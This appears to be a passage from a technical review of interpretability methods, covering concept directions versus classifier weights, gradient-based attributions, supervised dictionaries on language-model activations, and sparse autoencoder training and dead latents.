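Pahde and colleagues tested the vectors on image classifiers, using datasets in which they could add or remove a concept. They took the change in activations between two versions of the same image as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, and on all three datasets, the patterns were closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. The weights were better at detecting whether the concept was present. The patterns' closeness to the true direction is partly a result of how that direction was defined, because the patterns and the average change between paired images are both differences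 of averages.

Model correction provides a more independent test. The researchers stamped a date on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset so that networks learned to use the stamp as a shortcut. They then trained the networks further with a penalty on how much the output changed along the estimated stamp direction. The table shows the accuracy when every test image has a stamp. The third column gives the result for the best of four classifier-based vectors.

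| Network | Uncorrected | Best classifier weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The pattern helped most in all three networks, but in ResNet18 it also lowered accuracy on unstamped images from 0.84 to 0.76. On artificially brightened X-rays of children's hands, ResNet18 did better with logistic regression weights (0.74) than with the pattern (0.67). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the brightness direction.

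*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) similarly criticizes computing each concept vector without regard to the other concepts. Regressing the activations on several labels at once would correct for the overlap, provided the other concepts are labelled.

Choosing images carefully can also reduce overlap. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) estimated a background direction from photographs of the same birds on land and on water. When they trained a vision model not to rely on the background, differences of averages worked better than the classifier weights they tested.

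In language models, too, the best direction depends on its purpose. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions ranging from a classifier's filter to the difference of averages. The direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was usually not the one that best changed the model's output. The best direction for changing the output was nearer to the difference of averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For sentiment in the main experiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect than the exact difference.

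Patterns can also be more reproducible than weights. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), differences between averages from two halves of the English data agreed at 0.858, compared with 0.516 for classifier weights. For Yoruba, neither agreed well (0.105 and −0.016).

### Nonlinear encoders

The encoder in Fallah and Rozell's face models has several nonlinear layers, so no single weight connects a pixel to a latent. The closest equivalent is the *gradient*, the derivative of the latent with respect to each pixel, which changes from image to image.

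Gradients have the same problem as filters. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with three channels, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is a disturbance and the target is s₁s₂. The encoder can compute the target as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The derivative with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero even though channel 3 contains only the disturbance. At s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is (1, −1, −2), and its largest entry in magnitude is the one for channel 3.

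If all three variables are independent and standard normal, regressing the whole dataset on s₁s₂ gives a blank atom, because s₁s₂ is uncorrelated with each variable. The blank atom correctly omits channel 3 but also misses channels 1 and 2. Gjølbye and colleagues instead approximate the model by a linear function near one input and regress nearby data on that function's output. With the covariances of the full dataset, this turns the gradient above into the correct pattern, proportional to (1, −1, 0).

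But their proof uses these full covariances, so it holds only for wide neighbourhoods. Weighting the data points with a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 around the input gives a pattern proportional to (1, −1, −1), in which the disturbance reappears. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighted data are nearly white and the pattern is almost the gradient.

On test images of simple shapes in noise, the method generally located the shapes better than other explanation methods. But plain edge detectors did as well or better when the shapes moved and rotated in spatially correlated noise. Gjølbye and colleagues caution that the method assumes some alignment between images, which natural photographs often lack.

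The ordinary regression works with any encoder, and Haufe and colleagues recommend it for nonlinear models, where they expect a direct conversion formula only in special cases. Gaussian data are one such case, because Stein's lemma gives

A = Cov(x) G Cov(z)⁻¹

where G contains the gradients of the latents averaged over the data. This is the linear formula with average gradients in place of filters. For the code x₁², the average gradient is zero, which agrees with its blank atom.

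A linear encoder returns a code of zero for the remainder of the fit, x − Az, so the atoms account for everything the encoder extracts. A nonlinear encoder can still extract information from the remainder. For x₁², the remainder is the entire stimulus, so encoding it returns the original code.

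## Language-model activations with known or learned features

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called *activations*. An analyst can use these activations as the data in the regression. An analyst who generated the text from known features can use those features as the code and doesn't need an encoder.

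### A grammar with 63 known variables

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, generated sentences from a tree of hidden variables. The tree starts with one random symbol. In each of five rounds, fixed rules replace every current symbol with a pair of symbols, and the last round gives the sentence's 32 tokens. Including the tokens, the tree has 63 nodes, each with one of the 32 values in the model's vocabulary. Each symbol can become any of eight pairs, and no two symbols share a pair, so the sentence determines the whole tree.

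They trained a five-layer transformer to predict each token from the ones before it, and it came very close to the lowest possible loss. For each layer and position, they then regressed the 768 activations on *indicator codes* for all 63 nodes. A node's indicator code has 32 entries, with a 1 for the node's value and 0 for the others. The full code therefore has 63 × 32 = 2,016 latents, and each node has 32 atoms, one for each value.

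Because every value has its own atom, a node's contribution can be any function of its value. The regression would therefore detect a node whose effect depends on the square of its value, which a regression on the numeric values themselves can miss. But it still misses effects that depend on a combination of nodes, and these end up in the residual.

The covariance matrix of the codes has no inverse, because the 32 entries for each node always add up to 1. As a result, adding the same vector to all 32 atoms of a node changes only the constant term. The pseudo-inverse selects the solution in which each node's atoms add up to zero. The codes have no other exact linear dependencies. A pair of tokens determines its parent, but this does not create a linear dependency because the parent is not a function of the first token plus a function of the second.

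To measure how much of the activations a node accounts for, Cagnetta and Acevedo define its strength as

S = tr(A_Z Σ_Z A_Zᵀ) / tr(Σ)

where A_Z holds the node's 32 atoms, Σ_Z is the covariance matrix of its indicator code, and Σ is that of the activations. The numerator is the variance of the node's contribution, summed over all 768 activations, and the denominator is their total variance. The strengths need not add up to the share that the whole regression explains, because contributions from correlated nodes overlap.

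In the first three layers, the strongest variable moves up the tree by roughly one level per layer. At position 8, it is the parent of the last two tokens in layer 1 (92% of the variance), the hidden variable above the last four tokens in layer 2 (79%), and the one above all eight in layer 3 (83%). Layer 5 represents more about the upcoming tokens than about those just seen. At position 30, the parent of the next pair accounts for 51% of the variance, while the parent of the pair just completed accounts for 8%.

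The description is less complete in the deeper layers. The residual is no more than about 2% in layer 1, but it is 30–50% at most positions in layer 4 and up to 67% in layer 5. All the results come from one grammar and one training run.

### A test on pairs of positions

The regressions also predict the *autocorrelation*, the average dot product between the centred and rescaled activations at two positions. Write the activations at positions s and t as A_s e + ε_s and A_t e + ε_t, where e is the centred code for the whole tree. The average product is then

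tr(A_t Cov(e) A_sᵀ) + E[ε_s · ε_t]

The two mixed terms are zero because least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the code. The first term is computed only from regressions at single positions, which don't use the relation between positions, so comparing it with the measured value is an independent test.

In layer 4, the predicted codes account for 55–95% of the measured autocorrelation at distances of one to seven tokens. Most of the rest comes from the residuals, mainly at the shortest distances. The autocorrelation also falls by a factor of 7 between distances 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between distances 7 and 8, where the tree predicts that a hidden variable drops out. In layer 5, the prediction fails, giving 2.6 times the measured value at distance 1.

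### What a linear probe would find

A *linear probe* predicts a variable from the activations, which is the reverse of the regression that estimates the dictionary. Researchers who analyze brain recordings would call the probe a filter and the dictionary atoms patterns.

Suppose an activation vector encodes only the first token. A probe can still partly predict the token's parent, because the grammar makes the two correlated. The joint regression instead gives the parent a strength of exactly zero, because it uses only the part of the parent's code that the other nodes cannot linearly predict. In the trained transformer, probes recovered 11–23% of a parent's variance wherever the layer encoded its children.

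A probe can also read a variable accurately when the variable accounts for little of the activation variance. In layer 3, one hidden variable was almost perfectly readable at positions where its strength, meaning its share of that variance, was less than about 10%. Probe accuracy therefore measures only whether a variable is readable.

### Supervised dictionaries for a real task

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used known features with an existing language model, GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first. A supervised dictionary approximates each activation vector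 as the average activation plus one atom for the value of each attribute.

Makelov and colleagues computed the atoms in two ways. The simpler method averages the activations over all sentences with a given attribute value and subtracts the overall average. The other uses least squares on indicator codes, solved with a pseudo-inverse. Each least-squares atom is also an average over the sentences with that value, but after subtracting the other attributes' contributions. With enough data, the two methods agree if the attributes are independent, as they are in this task. They used plain averages here but recommend least squares in general. If an analyst included the same attribute twice under two names, plain averages would count its contribution twice, while least squares would split it between the two copies.

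If an attribute is not linearly represented, its average-based atoms tend to zero as the data grow. This happens exactly when the best logistic regression predicts the attribute from the activations no better than a constant guess. For least squares, the same condition makes all the atoms of an independent attribute equal, so changing the attribute's value has no effect.

As with the complex cells, an attribute's atom can be zero even when the activations contain information about it. For example, the attribute could depend on whether two activations have the same sign. Atoms estimated from finite data are also never exactly zero. Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 sentences and at most 216 names, so each name had around 100 sentences or more. The sampling error in each coordinate is therefore up to about a tenth of the spread among sentences with the same name.

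They judged the dictionaries by what happened in the model:

- *Reconstruction:* They replaced activations with their approximations and checked whether the model still favoured the right name. They also removed the approximation, leaving only the average and the residual, and checked whether performance fell as far as with the average alone.
- *Editing:* They subtracted one value's atom, added another's, and compared the model's answer with its answer when they inserted activations from a sentence that really had the new value.
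- *Interpretation:* They checked whether each latent was active on the sentences with a particular property and silent on the others.

The supervised dictionaries did well on reconstruction, and their edits gave the same answer as the real substitution more than 80% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence for the repeated name, because leaving the activations unedited often gave the same answer too. A supervised dictionary passes the third test automatically, so the model's attention scores were split into products of atoms instead. Most products were close to zero, and the large ones mostly matched what earlier work had found about the task.

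### Learned codes and the regression solution

For ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of features. Sparse autoencoders learn the codes and the dictionary together, usually with an encoder that multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The decoder is linear. A standard version minimises the average of

‖x − Wz − b‖² + 2λ Σⱼ zⱼ

where W is the learned dictionary, b is a constant vector, and every column of W has length 1.

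If the columns of W could take any length, the best W for fixed codes would be the ordinary least-squares dictionary, since the penalty doesn't depend on W. The length limit, which stops training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the codes, moves the learned dictionary away from this solution.

Dorrell makes the relation exact by rewriting the objective. First let the columns have any length, and multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column. This changes the solution only by rescaling. For a column w and a latent whose values over all items add up to s, the penalty is then proportional to 2‖w‖s, which is never more than ‖w‖² + s². The two are equal when ‖w‖ = s, and rescaling can always achieve this. Replacing the penalty with the sum of squares therefore gives an equivalent problem in which W has an ordinary ridge penalty, and the best W is the ridge estimate. Substituting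 it back leaves an objective that contains only the codes:

tr[(λI + Z̄ᵀZ̄)⁻¹X̄ᵀX̄] + Σⱼ sⱼ²

Here X̄ and Z̄ are the centred data and codes. At the optimum, the data and codes completely determine the dictionary, so it adds no information beyond them.

Going back to columns of length 1 gives

W = X̄Z̄ᵀ(Z̄Z̄ᵀ + λS)⁻¹

where S is a diagonal matrix of the totals sⱼ. Each latent has its own ridge penalty, which matters most for latents with weak activity. Suppose a rare feature always contributes a vector of length 5 and λ is 0.5. The autoencoder gives it a code of about 4.5, so plain regression returns an atom of length 5/4.5, or 1.11, instead of 1. If the feature contributes a vector of length 1, the code is 0.5 and the regression atom has length 2. When latents are correlated, the penalty can also change an atom's direction by leaving part of one feature in another's atom.

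Top-K autoencoders keep only the k largest latents for each token and need no penalty on the codes. In principle, their trained decoder is close to the plain least-squares solution, apart from the effect of any extra loss terms.

Training may also stop before the decoder reaches its optimum, especially for rare features. Under plain gradient descent, a decoder column changes only on tokens where its latent is active. If latents are either on or off and no two are active on the same token, the column for a latent active on one token in 10,000 approaches the regression solution 1,000 times more slowly than the column for a latent active on one token in ten.

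Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, use a learning rule that makes rare and common features learn at the same rate near the solution. Their latents are randomly on or off. When the codes are held fixed, the rule settles at the least-squares dictionary for sampled codes, computed without centring. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, their method matched existing autoencoders at detecting concepts from a few latents after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the existing autoencoders. The method's iterative search for the codes probably also contributed to this result.

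*SplInterp* (2025) computes the decoder directly with a pseudo-inverse, adding a penalty with weight μ that keeps the decoder near its previous value and a penalty with weight α that keeps it small. If a latent is never active, its decoder column becomes μ/(μ + α) times its old value, so the column shrinks but keeps its direction from earlier in training.

### When an atom is not an image

An activation vector has no spatial layout (activation 12 is no closer to activation 13 than to activation 700), so a good atom need not look smooth when plotted. Analysts therefore can't rely on texture, as Fallah and Rozell did for faces, and need numerical tests instead.

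For known features, Cagnetta and Acevedo compared each strength with the amount expected from noise. A node with 32 values has 31 free atoms, so by chance it explains about 31/P of the residual variance, where P is the number of sentences. With 262,144 sentences, this is about 0.012%. They also estimated each strength with a quarter as many sentences, which should make a strength that is pure noise four times as large but hardly change a real one. They reported only strengths that changed by less than a factor of two.

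For learned features, an analyst can look at when a latent is active. Makelov and colleagues scored possible descriptions by precision (P, the share of a latent's active sentences that fit the description) and recall (R, the share of fitting sentences on which the latent is active), then combined the two into the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). A latent with a low score can still be informative. For example, one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 scores only 0.04, but its activity may be good evidence that a sentence fits the description.

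An autoencoder can also fail to learn a latent for a feature that is in the activations. In one part of GPT-2 Small, the name that appears once and the repeated name both affected the answer, but autoencoders trained on the task found many latents for the name that appears once and few for the repeated name. The supervised atoms for the repeated name were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the other name's atoms from the activations, the autoencoders found more latents for the repeated name. They call this effect feature occlusion.

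Stability is harder to use as a test for learned features than for known ones. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) states that changing the dictionary size or random seed can give substantially different features for the same activations. A split-half check with a fixed encoder would not reveal these differences.

### Dead latents

The most common test for unused latents in sparse autoencoders is to count how often each one is active. A latent that is never active is called *dead*. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) studies autoencoders for medical search and counts a latent as dead if it is never active on the training texts or training queries. With 9,216 latents and 64 active at a time, an average of 2,713 were dead. Adding a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents miss reduced that average to 38, though the number varied widely between runs.

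Many of these latents therefore died because of how training went, even though the data still had something for them to represent. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) identifies one cause, which is that in some models a few activations have averages that are very large compared with their variation. If an activation is always near 50, a latent with a weight of −0.1 on it gets an input of about −5 from it. If the other activations add variation with a standard deviation of 1, the latent almost never becomes positive. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2's activations, but over 70% died on those of the protein model AlphaFold3.

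Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the ratio of the average activation's length to the activations' typical variation predicted the initial share of dead latents, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 depending on the type of death. Latents can recover if the autoencoder's constant term learns the average, but this is very slow when the ratio is high. Centring the activations before training would prevent the problem.

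Other latents are idle because they are not needed to represent the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. In this theory, an extra latent cannot lower the loss of an optimised dictionary if no item's residual is longer than λ. Dead latents in a dictionary with residuals longer than λ therefore suggest that training failed to use those latents.

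The count of dead latents also depends on the cutoff. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) uses a common rule during training that calls a latent dead after 1,000 tokens without activity. A latent active on one token in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being called dead in any given 1,000-token stretch. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, also reports that some supposedly dead latents were still occasionally active. Those autoencoders seem to have settled into poor solutions.

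In a long sample, almost every latent may be active at least once even if many are rarely used. In Baker and Li's standard Top-K model, 99.3% of the 2,048 latents were active at least once in a million tokens, but 75.4% were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all latents were used equally. A latent in that group could still be active on up to 12,500 tokens, so many of them could be informative.

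Sampled codes work badly here, although they were the safer choice for finding unused latents in ordinary variational autoencoders. When Baker and Li added learned sampling noise before the Top-K selection, the noise was much larger than the gap between the last latent selected and the first one left out. Two passes over the same token then selected sets with an overlap of only 0.109 (shared latents divided by all latents selected in either pass), compared with 0.067 by chance, so a regression on such codes would mostly describe the noise in the selection. The share of variance explained also fell from 0.900 to 0.329, and removing the divergence penalty raised it only to 0.351.

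### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

An active latent may still have an arbitrary atom. In Baker and Li's models, 256 latents are active at a time in a 512-dimensional space. Any 256 random atoms span half of the dimensions, so with coefficients of either sign they can reproduce about half of a vector's squared length on average. Choosing the best 256 atoms for each token reproduces more. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are real features.

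*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with ones that have a frozen decoder or encoder. A language model's predictions were only modestly worse when its activations were replaced with reconstructions from the frozen versions rather than the trained ones. A version that allowed small changes to the decoder's columns matched, and sometimes beat, fully trained autoencoders. Classifiers that used five latents to detect a concept did only 3–8% worse with the frozen versions.

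Makelov and colleagues found a clearer difference with editing. Among autoencoders trained on the task, those with random, frozen decoders were much worse at changing the model's answer than those with learned decoders. But autoencoders trained on general web text did no better than the frozen ones, and often had no noticeable effect until 32 or more latents were changed. They did not tune the training exhaustively, so better-tuned autoencoders might have performed better.

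An untrained network's activations are a useful baseline for those of the trained network. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that only 32 different tokens can appear at position 1 of their sentences, and only 256 different pairs at positions 1 and 2. The activations have 768 dimensions, so even a random layer usually makes every property of these tokens linearly readable, and a successful probe at these positions is no evidence of what the network has learned.

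Before training, the autocorrelation was already about 0.013 in layer 1 and 0.066 in layer 4 at every distance between positions, because each untrained layer averages the earlier tokens almost uniformly. Training removed this constant part and added the steps one at a time. Each step appeared one stage after the model had learned the corresponding hidden variable, as judged by its loss.
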